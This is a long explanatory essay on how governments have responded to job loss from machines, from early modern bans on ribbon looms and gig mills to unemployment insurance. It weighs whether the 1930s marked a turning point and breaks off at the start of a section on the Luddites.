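# How governments have responded to mass job loss from new technology, and whether the 1930s were a turning point

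## Jobs lost to machines and the ways governments can respond

Since the late eighteenth century, new machines and methods have repeatedly eliminated work on which large numbers of people depended. At different times, governments have banned machines or sent troops to guard them. They have also fed the destitute through parishes, insured workers against lost wages, hired them for public works and paid for them to learn a new trade. Many accounts treat the 1930s, the decade of the Great Depression, as a turning point, before which governments mostly left displaced workers without help and after which they mostly protected them. This claim is hard to test without first defining terms, because economists have used "technological unemployment" to mean several different things.

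### Displacement and unemployment

Displacement is the loss of a particular job or trade because a machine or a new method now does the work. A displaced worker may find another job the following week or may never find one. Technological unemployment is joblessness that exists because other employers have not hired the displaced workers. Cyclical unemployment comes from a general fall in spending and recedes when spending recovers.

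Economists often leave the term "technological unemployment" undefined. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, searched twelve leading economics journals for the term and closely read the 133 relevant articles, 85 of which offered no definition. Ninety-seven stated or implied that technological unemployment was possible in theory and only four denied it, but Küsters and Schneider suspect that some of this agreement rests on misunderstanding. If weavers lose work after power looms arrive, for example, a writer thinking of one occupation will call that technological unemployment, while a writer thinking of the national unemployment rate may say that none occurred.

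They recommend stating the scale and duration of technological unemployment each time. Aggregate technological unemployment is a rise in the overall unemployment rate, occupational technological unemployment affects one trade, and individual technological unemployment affects one worker. It is permanent if total demand for labour falls and nothing makes up the loss, and impermanent if the workers eventually find jobs or stop looking. History offers few examples of the permanent, economy-wide loss that many people now worry about. Schneider and Vipond (2023) note in *The Past and Future of Work* that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over two hundred years. Governments instead faced the ruin of particular trades, whose effects could last for much of a working life.

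The number of jobs lost can also differ from the number of workers dismissed. The economic historian Hillary Vipond used British census records from 1851 to 1911 to follow English bootmaking as it mechanised. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones emerged, yet working bootmakers rarely lost their jobs. The old trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. A government that looked only for dismissed bootmakers would have missed the young men who needed other work.

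### Telling machines from slumps

The American economist Sumner Slichter, who probably coined the term "technological unemployment" in 1928, attributed that year's unemployment to both the business cycle and technical progress. He thought violent swings in the cycle had hidden technology's role in earlier decades. In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian-born theorist of "creative destruction", went further and argued that cyclical unemployment is itself technological, because innovation drives the cycle. He conceded that no unemployment is purely technological except in the very short run.

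Unemployment caused by machines is hard to separate from unemployment caused by a slump, even if one doesn't accept Schumpeter's theory of the cycle. Alvin Hansen, another economist of the 1930s whom Küsters and Schneider discuss, pointed out that booms supply the new jobs for people whom machines have displaced. If a worker lost a job to a machine in 1928 and was still unemployed in 1932, the machine had ended the first job and the slump had kept the worker from finding another.

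Figures on job losses are often missing for earlier periods. Vipond observes, in the Economic History Society's *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, that nobody had counted the workers whom new machines left temporarily unemployed. Britain had no national unemployment statistics during the Industrial Revolution, so Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, used more than 200 written sources to reconstruct what happened to women who spun yarn by hand. Much of the loss took the form of scarce, irregular or seasonal work, which even a modern unemployment count would partly miss. Historians' doubts that machines caused mass unemployment in this period therefore rest partly on a lack of data.

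### When a machine doubles output

Whether a machine reduces the number of jobs in a trade depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose a town has 1,000 weavers who each make 10 yards of cloth a day, or 10,000 yards in all, and a new loom lets each of them make 20. If wages are the only cost and competition forces sellers to pass the whole saving on to buyers, the price halves.

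| Daily sales at the new price | Weavers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 yards | 750 | 250 fewer |
| 20,000 yards | 1,000 | none |
| 30,000 yards | 1,500 | 500 more |

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019) gives a general rule for how output per worker affects employment in a trade. Employment is L = D(p)/A, where D(p) is the quantity demanded at price p and A is output per worker. With competition, the price is p = w/A, where w is the wage. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If wages and incomes stay the same, a one per cent gain in output per worker changes employment by about ε − 1 per cent, so employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

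Jobs are harder to preserve in real trades. In 1940 the economist Hans Staehle listed four things that affect the outcome: how much labour the machine saves, how far that lowers costs, how far lower costs lower prices, and how buyers respond. Suppose wages make up only half the cost of the cloth and yarn the other half. Doubling each weaver's output then cuts the total cost by a quarter. If the mill owners keep half of that saving as profit, the price falls by only an eighth. Sales must still double to keep all 1,000 weavers at work, and a price cut of an eighth will rarely achieve that.

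Bessen finds that output per worker in the American cotton industry rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Those figures imply that the industry came to need more than three times as much labour. Later, production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, which Bessen attributes partly to foreign trade but mostly to technology and changing demand. Demand changed because people who own few clothes buy many more when cloth gets cheaper, but people who already own plenty do not. An industry can therefore mechanise for generations without losing jobs and then start to lose them, even if the pace of invention stays the same.

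The model covers machines that help a worker produce more, not machines that replace a worker entirely, which Bessen considers rare. It also counts the jobs in an industry without tracking who holds them. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* describes how cheap factory yarn raised the demand for hand-loom weavers from the 1780s, but this did not help the women who had spun yarn at home.

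### The workers' other chances

In the first row of the table, 250 weavers lose their jobs. In a good year, 200 of them might find other work within a few months, leaving 50 technologically unemployed. In a slump, perhaps only 50 would find work, leaving 200 unemployed, four times as many, even though the same loom displaced the same number of weavers.

The number of layoffs also depends on how quickly the machine spreads. If 3 per cent of the weavers retire or leave each year and the mills hire no one new, the workforce falls from 1,000 to about 737 in ten years. The mills can therefore adopt the loom over a decade without laying anyone off, which is close to what happened in bootmaking. If they all install it within a year, they must lay off more than 200 people.

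Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist with experience of the cotton trade, argued in 1803 that workers displaced by machines could find other jobs, because building and maintaining machines creates work and cheaper goods stimulate demand in other trades. David Ricardo at first took a similar view, but in 1821 he argued that money an employer spends on machinery comes out of the fund that pays wages, so a country's net income could rise while employment fell. Later economists mostly sided with Say about the long run. His case is weaker in the short run, because the new jobs may be in another town or need another skill. Norman Simler wrote in 1964 that workers laid off in a downturn can return to the same sort of job, while displaced workers must find a different sort, often after a long wait and at much lower pay. Bessen (2019) similarly acknowledges in *Automation and Jobs* that automation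 may force workers into disruptive moves between industries even if it causes no mass unemployment.

### What governments can do

Public responses differ in what they offer the worker and in whether they touch the machine.

| Response | For the worker | To the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Banning or limiting machines | Preserves the existing job while the ban holds | Stops it or slows its spread |
| Protecting machines by force | Offers nothing, and punishes those who resist | Secures its use |
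| Poor relief | Keeps the destitute alive, often on harsh terms | Leaves it alone |
| Unemployment insurance | Replaces part of the wage, usually for a limited time | Leaves it alone |
| Work relief | Provides a temporary public job | Leaves it alone |
| Work sharing | Keeps more people employed, on shorter hours and often less pay | Leaves it in place and divides the remaining work |
| Adjustment policy | Helps with the move to a different job | Leaves it alone, and may soften opposition to it |

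Poor relief and unemployment insurance both support people without work, but on different grounds. A parish or town uses taxes to give poor relief to people because they are destitute. Unemployment insurance, funded by contributions, taxes or both, pays a benefit as a right to workers who lose their jobs. Under the Ghent system, which began in the Belgian city around 1900, trade unions ran the insurance with public subsidies. The distinction between relief and insurance is less clear when officials apply a means test, which checks a person's or household's income and savings before they pay.

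Work relief gives public jobs to people who would otherwise receive relief. Jean-Baptiste Say recommended something similar. He thought machines spread slowly enough that a government has time to employ displaced workers in building canals and roads. Adjustment policy covers retraining, job placement and grants for moving house.

Say opposed bans on machines. If one country forbids a machine, he argued, its neighbours will adopt it and undersell the handmade goods, so the workers lose their customers anyway and get none of the new jobs. Ricardo still agreed with him on this after 1821. The argument is strong for a trading country but weaker for a protected market, where buyers cannot buy the cheaper foreign product. Work sharing also has critics. Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* traced much of the agitation for a shorter week to the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that the amount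 of work is fixed.

Some proposals do not fit into a single row of the table. Slichter wanted firms to pay a dismissal wage to each worker they replaced with a machine, which would have compensated the worker and made the machine more expensive to install. A 1780 booklet proposed a tax on spinning machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the earliest proposal for an automation tax.

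### Active and passive responses

Displaced workers sometimes get help from programmes created for other purposes. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, call a response active when a government acts deliberately because of a technological change, and passive when an existing programme takes in the people affected. Their main example of a passive response is England's Old Poor Law of 1601, which required every parish to tax itself to support its poor. The law grew out of the disastrous harvests of 1596 and 1597, but two centuries later it was supporting people who had lost their work to machines. Similarly, American disability insurance, which Congress designed for people unable to work, took in many people who lost jobs as factory employment declined.

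Vickers and Ziebarth class the Poor Law reform of 1834 as a more active response to industrialisation, although it aimed to restrict help to the poor by ending relief outside the workhouse and making the workhouse itself a deterrent. The label is debatable because, although the reform followed the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines, the commissioners who proposed it complained chiefly that parish relief was dragging down wages. Governments often have such mixed motives, so a history limited to laws about machines would leave out much of the help that workers received. Treating every welfare payment as a response to machines, however, would credit governments with intentions they never had.

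### Measuring delay and change

The delay before help arrives has three parts. The recognition lag runs from the displacement to the first official acknowledgement, such as an inquiry's report. The decision lag runs from that acknowledgement to a law, and the delivery lag runs from the law to the first help for workers. If a trade begins to cut jobs in 1900, an inquiry confirms it in 1908, parliament legislates in 1910 and the first payments go out in 1912, the lags are eight, two and two years. A passive response skips the first two lags because the law already exists. The starting date is the least certain part of any such measurement, since machines usually spread over decades. Counting from the first mass dismissals instead of the first installation can shorten the recognition lag by a generation.

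A turning point is a date after which governments respond differently in kind and do not return to the earlier practice. A new legal right to benefit would qualify where destitute people could previously only apply for help, but a larger sum paid through the same relief office would not. An emergency programme that closes when the emergency ends does not qualify either, however many people it employed. The change must also occur in more than one country. Countries may change at different times, in which case no single decade is the turning point. The 1930s raise a further problem, because a scheme for people waiting out a slump can meet all these conditions and still do little for workers whose trade is never coming back.

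The main episodes, by date:

| Episode | Dates |
|---|---|
| Old Poor Law, England | 1601 |
| Bans on ribbon looms, continental Europe | 1600s |
| Decline of hand spinning, Britain | about 1770 to the 1830s |
| Luddite movement, England | 1811–1816 |
| Decline of hand-loom weaving, Britain | about 1820 to the 1850s |
| Swing riots, England | 1830 |
| New Poor Law, England and Wales | 1834 |
| Ghent system, Belgium | from about 1900 |
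| National Insurance Act, Britain | 1911 |
| Great Depression | 1929–1939 |
| Social Security Act, United States | 1935 |
| Automation debate, United States | 1960s |
| Debate over AI and jobs | 2010s to 2026 |

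## Four views of what changed in the 1930s

Scholars have explained what changed in the 1930s in four main ways. Their answers differ partly because they started with different questions: why workers stopped smashing machines, whether governments ever planned their help, when countries adopted unemployment insurance, and why some countries treated workers much better than others.

### The technology trap and the way out of it

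In *The Technology Trap*, Frey (2019) bases a long history of automation on two premises, that workers resist a machine when they expect to lose from it and that rulers decide whether the resistance succeeds. Carl Benedikt Frey is an economic historian at Oxford, best known for estimating in 2013, with Michael Osborne, that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk from computers.

Frey uses the term "technology trap" for the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, when rulers often blocked or banned new machines and so kept growth slow. He told Aviva Investors that craft guilds had political influence and would not tolerate anything that threatened their members' work, and that monarchs sided with the guilds against inventors. Monarchs also feared that craftsmen without work might riot. A review of Frey's book for FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, also uses the term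 for the present danger that people who lose by automation may block it again, leaving everyone less prosperous later.

In Frey's account, Britain escaped the trap because political power shifted. A commercial class that profited from machines gained influence in Parliament, and rivalry with other states persuaded the rest of the elite that holding back invention would weaken the country abroad. Frey notes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* that the guilds also lost power as markets integrated. British governments then defended machines against workers. They made machine-breaking punishable by death from 1769 and, according to Frey and Rahbari's *Automation and its enemies*, deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites.

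Frey considers the Luddites' hostility to machines rational. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker grew by 46 per cent and real weekly wages by only 12 per cent, and cheaper cloth did not make up for the loss of a craft. Later generations gained a great deal, but the Luddites could not have known this. Most of them could not vote, so they could only petition or riot.

In Acumen's *We have been here before*, an interview about the book, Frey lists several reasons why twentieth-century Americans did not smash machines in the age of electricity and the combustion engine. Many of the new technologies created jobs in industries such as cars, telephones and electrical machinery. People left the land for better-paid factory work, so farms often mechanised only after their cheap labour had gone. Governments spread the losses more widely, and the welfare state that followed the Great Depression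 made losing a job less harsh. Unions, often together with management, helped to move workers between jobs inside a company. High schools prepared farmers' children for the new work.

Frey is more cautious about the welfare state than summaries of the argument tend to be, saying only that spreading the losses was "probably" part of the reason and suggesting that schooling may have mattered more. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) also treats the availability of jobs as the main explanation. Automation ended the work of railroad telegraphers, telephone operators and longshoremen, but manufacturing was still expanding and Americans were staying in school longer, so most workers could move to better-paid jobs. Workers and unions "battled to maximise their gains from progress" instead of fighting the machines, according to a passage from Frey's book quoted in Liam Kennedy's review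 for LSE.

The dates support this cautious version. Electrification, the car industry and the spread of high schools were all well under way before 1930, so a welfare state that came after the Depression cannot explain why workers accepted machines in the 1910s and 1920s. When electric light threatened the jobs of New York's lamplighters in April 1907, they went on strike and left some 25,000 gaslights unlit. That was 25 years before any American state passed an unemployment insurance law. One strike is weak evidence, but it suggests that American workers were already protesting in ways other than breaking machines.

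Resistance has also returned even though the welfare state remains. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 85 per cent of Americans favoured restricting machines to hazardous work, and Frey and colleagues found that Donald Trump's vote in 2016 rose most where factories had installed more robots. Frey argues that the gains no longer reach most workers, since American labour productivity has grown eight times faster than hourly pay since 1979. Benefits alone, then, have not reconciled people to automation, though they may reduce the fear of it. Frey remarked in DLD's *The Impact of Automation* that Swedes worry about automation much less than Americans, many of whom would lose their health insurance along with their jobs.

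### Protection improvised in a slump

Vickers and Ziebarth start from the premise that it is hard to predict what a new technology will do. People tend to overestimate its effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, a rule known as Amara's law. Lawmakers therefore cannot design institutions in advance for the disruption. Instead, they rely on existing laws or improvise, with mixed success.

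Vickers and Ziebarth's second premise is that the unemployment of the 1930s was, with hindsight, "clearly cyclical and not structural". They accept that technology was advancing, and cite the economic historian Alexander Field, who judges 1929 to 1941 the most technologically progressive period of comparable length in American history, with new materials such as nylon and Teflon and advances in transport and communications. But the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, was a response to the slump. They conclude that the United States dealt with decades of industrial change through a crisis "only tangentially related" to the technology.

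Vickers and Ziebarth still treat the New Deal as a change in kind, and the War on Poverty of the 1960s as a change of degree. By their account, the Social Security Act of 1935 created the first federally run income support programme, covering the elderly, the unemployed, disabled people and children without fathers. The New Deal also encouraged collective bargaining and a shorter working week. If they are right, the 1930s were a turning point for American government, although displaced workers benefited largely by accident.

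They also concede that many people in the 1930s believed machines were causing the unemployment, and that this belief fed the discussion of government action that led to the New Deal. A mistaken theory of unemployment could therefore have helped to pass the laws. In that case, technology affected the politics of the decade more than it affected unemployment.

Vickers and Ziebarth warn that if it takes a slump for governments to protect displaced workers, automation during prosperous years may lead to no protection at all. They point to the spread of computers from about 1980 to 2000, when the federal government did little for the workers who lost out. Huge numbers of Americans also left farming with little public help during the industrialisation of the late nineteenth century. Yet the United States had severe depressions after 1873 and 1893 too, and neither led to national unemployment insurance,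 so something besides a slump must have been different in the 1930s.

### Three waves of unemployment insurance

Part of the answer may be that unemployment insurance was unusually hard to pass. The political scientists Herbert Obinger and Carina Schmitt argue that it was the most controversial branch of social protection. Critics objected to paying people who were fit to work, and often blamed unemployment on idleness or drink. Employers feared that workers with benefits would refuse low wages and that the money would end up in strike funds. Farmers did not want to pay for what they saw as an urban problem. Insurance experts doubted that unemployment could be insured against, because workers or employers can cause it deliberately and voluntary schemes attract the people most likely to claim. A state also needed labour statistics and employment exchanges to run a scheme, so only fairly industrialised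 countries could attempt it.

An emergency weakens these objections by putting more people at risk. If one worker in twenty expects to lose a job, insurance looks to the other nineteen like a charge for somebody else's misfortune. If a crisis raises the figure to one in four, many people who used to feel safe will want to share the risk. Governments may also fear unrest or revolution, which gives them a reason to override employers and farmers.

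War was an emergency of this sort. In LSE's *How war helped facilitate the introduction of unemployment insurance in the West* (2020), Obinger and Schmitt explain that the horrors of total war created a huge demand for social protection, and that every belligerent had to return many soldiers to the labour market and give them an income in the meantime. Their *World war and welfare legislation in western countries* (2020) tests the idea more widely, across 16 countries and four kinds of programme: pensions, sickness and maternity benefits, unemployment compensation and family allowances. It uses Poisson regression, a statistical method for counts, to estimate whether governments adopted or reformed more programmes when war had hit the country hard. The results suggest that war affected pensions and health care as well as help for the unemployed.

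On this view, unemployment insurance came in three waves. The first and largest followed the First World War, the second came in the Great Depression, and the third came during and after the Second World War. By 1950 only 26 countries had a national scheme. The American law of 1935 belongs to the second wave, so the 1930s look like a beginning mainly to Americans.

The comparison between countries is stronger evidence than the dates. Wars, their aftermath and the Depression fill most of the years from 1914 to 1950, so almost any law from the period follows some emergency. Italy, Austria, Germany, Belgium and Poland saw fighting on their soil in the First World War, and each adopted a national scheme within a decade of the armistice. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand sent troops overseas while their economies boomed, and none of them passed such a law in those years. The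 Netherlands and Switzerland were neutral but acted during the war, because disrupted trade had put their people out of work. Joblessness and the fear of it seem to have mattered more than the fighting.

The theory fits France, Norway, Denmark and Britain less well, because all four legislated before 1914, in peacetime. Obinger and Schmitt treat these laws as small experiments, and even the British scheme, the only compulsory one among them, covered just 2.25 million workers, according to the LSE post. Counting laws can also overstate how much a period achieved. Finland's 1917 scheme had little practical importance between the wars, and the Depression led several countries that already had insurance to cut it.

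### Votes, unions and parties

Emergencies can push governments to act, but they do not determine whom a government protects or how well. Walter Korpi, a Swedish sociologist, developed power-resources theory to explain why this differs between countries. Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, summarises the theory's premises. Owners of capital have great power over workers and the state, because workers have nothing to sell but their labour. One worker can do little about this, but workers who organise in unions and parties can challenge the owners' power if their organisations become strong enough. Voting allows workers to turn their numbers into laws.

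If this is correct, countries with stronger labour movements should have larger and more equal welfare states. Iversen and Soskice (2009) acknowledge that many studies link the size and structure of welfare states to the historical strength of the left and its alliances with the middle classes. They favour a different explanation, which starts from the political and economic institutions on which each country built its capitalism.

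Other scholars give employers much of the credit, arguing that some firms gained from social insurance and allied with workers to obtain it. Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, disagrees. He finds that employers were often antagonists of welfare expansion, sometimes consenters (accepting laws they would not have proposed) and very rarely protagonists. An employer's testimony for a bill that is about to pass anyway is therefore poor evidence that employers wanted it.

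Gøsta Esping-Andersen, a Danish sociologist who worked with Korpi, first applied the theory to Scandinavia. According to *Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (Emmenegger, Kvist and colleagues, 2015), his 1985 book attributed the Scandinavian model mainly to strong social democratic labour movements. Five years later, in *The Three Political Economies of the Welfare State* (1990), he concluded that class strength was not enough by itself. He added two other causes: the coalitions that workers' parties formed and the institutions a country had inherited.

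Phenomenal World (2020) illustrates how coalitions could shape welfare benefits. In Germany and France the left had to work with the Church, which led to fairly generous benefits that depended on traditional family roles. In Britain and Ireland the labour movement failed to build lasting coalitions, and the state offered limited, means-tested benefits, mostly to the very poor. The Scandinavian countries built universal schemes.

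Esping-Andersen also objected to measuring a welfare state by how much it spends, and proposed looking instead at social citizenship, the rights people hold as members of a society. The distinction matters for the 1930s, when budgets grew in many countries because so many people were out of work.

The theory applies to job loss from any cause. A weaver replaced by a loom and a docker idle in a slump have the same claim on the state, and their chances of getting help depend on how well workers are organised. The turning point should also differ from country to country. In New Zealand, a Labour government first took office in 1935 and introduced tax-funded unemployment benefits three years later. A historian of Britain applying the theory might focus on the growth of the unions and the Labour Party and not treat the 1930s as a turning point.

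Some cases don't fit the theory well. A Liberal government passed Britain's insurance law of 1911. Japan had no significant labour movement in the 1930s, yet it set up a welfare ministry in 1938 after the army lobbied for one, and national health insurance soon followed. In the United States, union membership peaked during the Second World War, after the New Deal had strengthened the unions' legal position, so labour's power there was at least partly a result of the laws it is meant to explain.

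### How far the views fit together

Most of what the four accounts claim can be true at once. A slump or a war puts people out of work and quiets opposition to unemployment insurance. Organised workers and their allies then shape the law. Years later, the same scheme serves as a passive response to job loss from machines, and the displaced workers it pays have less reason to resist the machines.

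Sweden went through the early part of this sequence. The Depression helps explain why it adopted national unemployment insurance in 1934, as does a bargain between the left and the farmers' party that helped get the measure through parliament. Obinger and Schmitt similarly find in their statistical work that left-wing governments and the severity of war both promoted unemployment insurance. They and Korpi disagree about how much each cause mattered, but each side allows for the cause the other emphasizes.

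Frey's view of unions is also close to that of the power-resources school. New Statesman (2023) reports research finding that robots tend to eliminate jobs in the United States and create them in Germany. Frey attributes the difference to collective bargaining, arguing that workers with bargaining power can move to new jobs when robots take over their old ones. This partly answers the FEPS review's objection that the book treats technology as given. Early manufacturers knew they could design machines to avoid relying on skilled artisans, so whether an invention replaces workers or helps them depends partly on who has the power to choose it.

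Since the accounts overlap so much, it helps to ask what evidence would count against each of them.

| View | Main reason for protection or peace | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Frey | Workers shared in the gains, and the state and unions spread the losses | Workers stopped resisting well before they shared in either, or kept resisting afterwards |
| Vickers and Ziebarth | Governments improvised in a slump | Lawmakers designed their main programmes for workers whom machines had replaced |
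| Obinger and Schmitt | Emergencies put many people at risk at once | Many countries adopted broad schemes in calm years, or the hardest-hit countries did not |
| Power-resources school | Workers had votes, unions, parties and allies | Countries with weak labour movements granted equally generous rights |

### Where they disagree

The views conflict most directly over what governments did before 1930. Frey told DLD that during the Industrial Revolution "we didn't manage it much at all". But Vickers and Ziebarth describe parish relief that was already supporting displaced workers, and they cite research by Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun which found that the Old Poor Law reduced food riots for most of the eighteenth century. If so, the British state was spreading losses, and reducing unrest by doing so, long before the welfare state. The insurance laws that followed the First World War also make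 1930 a late starting point for much of Europe.

Vickers and Ziebarth's view depends most on what caused unemployment in the 1930s. If machines had eliminated a large share of the missing jobs, the New Deal would have been a response to technology, whatever policymakers called it. Korpi could accept either cause. So could Obinger and Schmitt, because mass unemployment creates the same pressure for insurance whatever its cause.

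It is harder to settle why the laws passed, because emergencies and strong labour movements often arrived together. The United States helps separate the two. It saw no fighting at home in the First World War, and its unions were weaker in 1935 than they later became. Many Americans also blamed machines for their troubles, so an account of the American law has to weigh the slump, the organised pressure and the fear of technology separately.

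Frey's argument depends on the laws having helped workers whose trades had permanently disappeared, or at least having made them less afraid. Obinger and Schmitt count laws and Esping-Andersen compares rights, but neither measure shows whether displaced workers found other jobs or what those jobs paid.

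## Did governments before 1930 stop machines or protect them?

The evidence broadly supports Frey's account that rulers at first blocked machines and British governments later protected them. But smugglers and manufacturers evaded many of the early bans, some bans had little to do with jobs, and a few continental governments switched to protecting machines as early as Britain did.

### Bans on the ribbon loom

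City councils restricted new tools long before the Industrial Revolution. In 1397 Cologne forbade tailors to use machines that pressed pinheads, according to the blog Wiser Today (2011). In 1561 the Nuremberg coppersmith Hans Spaichi invented an improved lathe. The city council first rewarded him, then harassed him and made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft. Later it offered to buy the lathe if he suppressed it, and finally threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. The council was probably protecting a trade advantage rather than trying to prevent unemployment, since it at first allowed sales within the craft.

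The ribbon loom fits Frey's account better. It could weave sixteen or twenty ribbons at a time, compared with one on an ordinary loom, and a boy with no training could work some versions. It appeared in the Netherlands or Germany around 1600, and governments restricted it for much of the next 150 years.

| Year | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1623 | Dutch Republic | Limited the loom's use, and renewed the limits in 1639 and 1648 |
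| 1661 | Dutch Republic | Allowed somewhat wider use |
| 1664 | Spanish Netherlands | Banned the loom |
| 1676 | Cologne | Banned the loom |
| 1685 | Holy Roman Empire | Banned the loom across Germany, and renewed the ban in 1719 |
| 1720 | Saxony | Issued its own ban |
| 1765 | Saxony | Lifted the ban and paid weavers to install looms |

Fear for jobs was clearly a motive. The Dutch authorities justified the 1623 limits by citing the injury and even ruin of many thousands of ribbon weavers. In Leiden, magistrates had banned a similar machine after weavers rioted.

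The bans were hard to enforce. In 1664 officials in the Spanish Netherlands complained that traders were smuggling in machine-made goods from Vianen and Culemborg. A city that banned the loom on its own risked losing the trade to its neighbours, which may be why the councils of Augsburg and Cologne lobbied for a ban across the empire. Hamburg's council reportedly ordered a loom burned in public.

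The imperial ban did not apply outside the empire. Around 1670, weavers in Basel had copied a Dutch loom and gained an edge over their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. Inside the empire, the king of Prussia paid for a Dutch loom near Berlin in 1718 or 1728, and the project brought in foreign workers to run it. When Saxony lifted its ban in 1765, its government explained that other German states had already dropped theirs. It then offered weavers 50 thalers for each large silk-ribbon loom they set up. The Prussian crown also ordered guilds to stop holding it against journeymen that they had worked on ribbon looms, so the guilds evidently kept resisting the looms after the king began to support them.

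Prussia and Saxony were subsidising a labour-saving machine before Britain passed its 1769 law against destroying mills. This weakens Frey and Rahbari's claim that British governments were the first to side with inventors instead of rioting workers. Britain stands out more for the force it later used.

Two more famous stories from this period are poor evidence. The first is that the council of Danzig murdered the inventor of the ribbon loom. Its source is a book published in 1636 by an Italian abbot, Secondo Lancellotti. He reported that a man named Anthony Moller had seen the loom in Danzig about fifty years earlier, and that the council had secretly strangled or drowned the inventor because it feared the loom would turn workmen into beggars. A second-hand report of a secret killing, written half a century later, is not enough to establish that it happened.

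In the other story, Elizabeth I refuses William Lee a patent for his knitting frame around 1589 because the machine would make beggars of hand knitters. The speech that writers attribute to her comes from much later accounts. Even if she refused for that reason, she only denied Lee a monopoly on the machine and did not forbid anyone to build it. Stocking frames later became common in the English Midlands.

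### The English gig mill

England's best-known ban is a 1551 statute against the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap of woollen cloth with prickly teasel heads. Cloth finishers called shearmen otherwise did this by hand. *Horningsham Mills*, a local history of a Wiltshire site, reports that one man and a boy could do as much with the machine in two hours as thirty men could do in a day.

The main reason for the ban may have been cloth quality rather than job loss. English cloth exports fell sharply in the 1550s, and many people blamed the poor quality of the cloth. Parliament passed detailed rules on the size and weight of cloth at about the same time. In 1640 a royal commission still listed gig mills among the causes of the trade's decline because they could damage the fabric. *Employment preservation and textile regulation in early modern England, 1550–1640* argues, however, that governments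 of the period considered it important to keep people in work. The two aims overlapped, since weavers could lose their jobs if bad cloth drove away exporters' customers.

Concern about unemployment could also lead the government to relax its rules. Victoria County History's *Textile industries since 1550* (1959), a study of the Wiltshire trade, describes an act of 1555 that limited the number of looms country employers could run. By 1576 the government had exempted Wiltshire, Gloucestershire and Somerset because enforcing the limit would have put people out of work.

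The gig mill survived its ban. According to the Stroudwater Textile Trust, Gloucestershire's clothiers, the merchants who organised cloth production, consistently ignored the statute. They petitioned for controls during recessions and disregarded them when trade was good. Wiltshire clothiers also used the machine on coarse cloth in the early eighteenth century. Crowds were sometimes more effective than the law. In August 1767, 500 shearmen from Wiltshire and Somerset destroyed a gig mill that William Everett, a wealthy clothier, had set up at Horningsham.

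### Parliament sides with the machine owners

Two years later, Parliament made it a capital crime for rioters to destroy a mill. After crowds wrecked spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, the county's magistrates argued that the machines had benefited the country, and that if Parliament banned them, foreigners would build them and take Britain's trade. Vickers and Ziebarth cite a 1765 work by a writer named Mildmay as evidence that this argument had already persuaded even opponents of the changes that resistance was useless.

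Competition inside England suggests that the fear was reasonable. In the 1790s Gloucestershire clothiers began to use gig mills on fine cloth, got a better finish and took trade from Wiltshire. Something similar happened in silk ribbons after a crowd burned an experimental steam factory in Coventry in 1831 and its backers gave up. By 1838 Congleton, Leek and Derby had 587 power looms, many of them making plain ribbons. Coventry was still the centre of the English ribbon trade, but its manufacturers were alarmed enough to build a large steam factory of their own.

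Wiltshire's clothiers began installing gig mills for fine cloth during a slump at the start of the nineteenth century. In 1803 John Anstie, a clothier, published a pamphlet on the "necessity" of improved machinery in the western counties. According to the Tolpuddle Martyrs Museum, shearmen in Warminster went on strike in 1802 and attackers burned down Clifford Mill. The shearmen also asked the authorities to apply the statute of 1551, which was still in force, and weavers tried to revive other disused laws.

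Parliament held two inquiries. The economic historian William Cunningham explains in *The Industrial Revolution* that nobody was sure the new gig mill was the same machine the Tudor statute had banned. The committee of 1806 concentrated on the quality of the work. Its members treated bad cloth as the reason for the statute, so once they were convinced that the machine did the job as well as hand workers or better, they had no wish to enforce the ban. The shearmen's loss of work was not enough to justify keeping it. Parliament abolished the restrictive woollen statutes in 1809.

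In this case Parliament heard the workers' petitions at length and then refused them, although Frey and Rahbari write that it ignored them. The refusal mattered because the shearmen had little chance of finding new work in their own trade. Cunningham notes that the shearing frame, a newer machine for finishing cloth, let employers do without some of their men, and he saw no hope that the woollen industry would expand. Cheaper cotton cloth had created jobs for weavers, but the shearmen could not expect cheaper finishing to do the same for them.

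Local officials were often less friendly to the clothiers than Parliament was. The Victoria County History finds that much of Wiltshire agreed with the workers and that magistrates were reluctant to help the clothiers during disturbances. Some smaller manufacturers also objected to measures that would favour their richer competitors.

Workers could therefore still win locally. In 1792 dragoons came to Trowbridge to quell a protest against the fly-shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. The protesters seem to have succeeded anyway, since most Wiltshire weavers had still never seen one eleven years later. A clothier from Bradford-on-Avon had opened a factory in Malmesbury, well away from the main cloth district, so he could use machinery without interference. The commercial class that Frey credits with changing British policy had more influence in Parliament than in some of the places where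 the machines would run.

### The Luddites and the Frame-Breaking Act

The most serious conflict began in 1811. The Luddites were strongest in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire, and took their name from Ned Ludd, a Leicestershire apprentice who had supposedly smashed a stocking frame. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, the historian Matthew Smith explains that they opposed machines such as the shearing frame but also demanded higher wages. The stocking frame was by then more than two hundred years old, so knitters who broke one were often putting pressure on an employer, a tactic known as "collective bargaining by riot".

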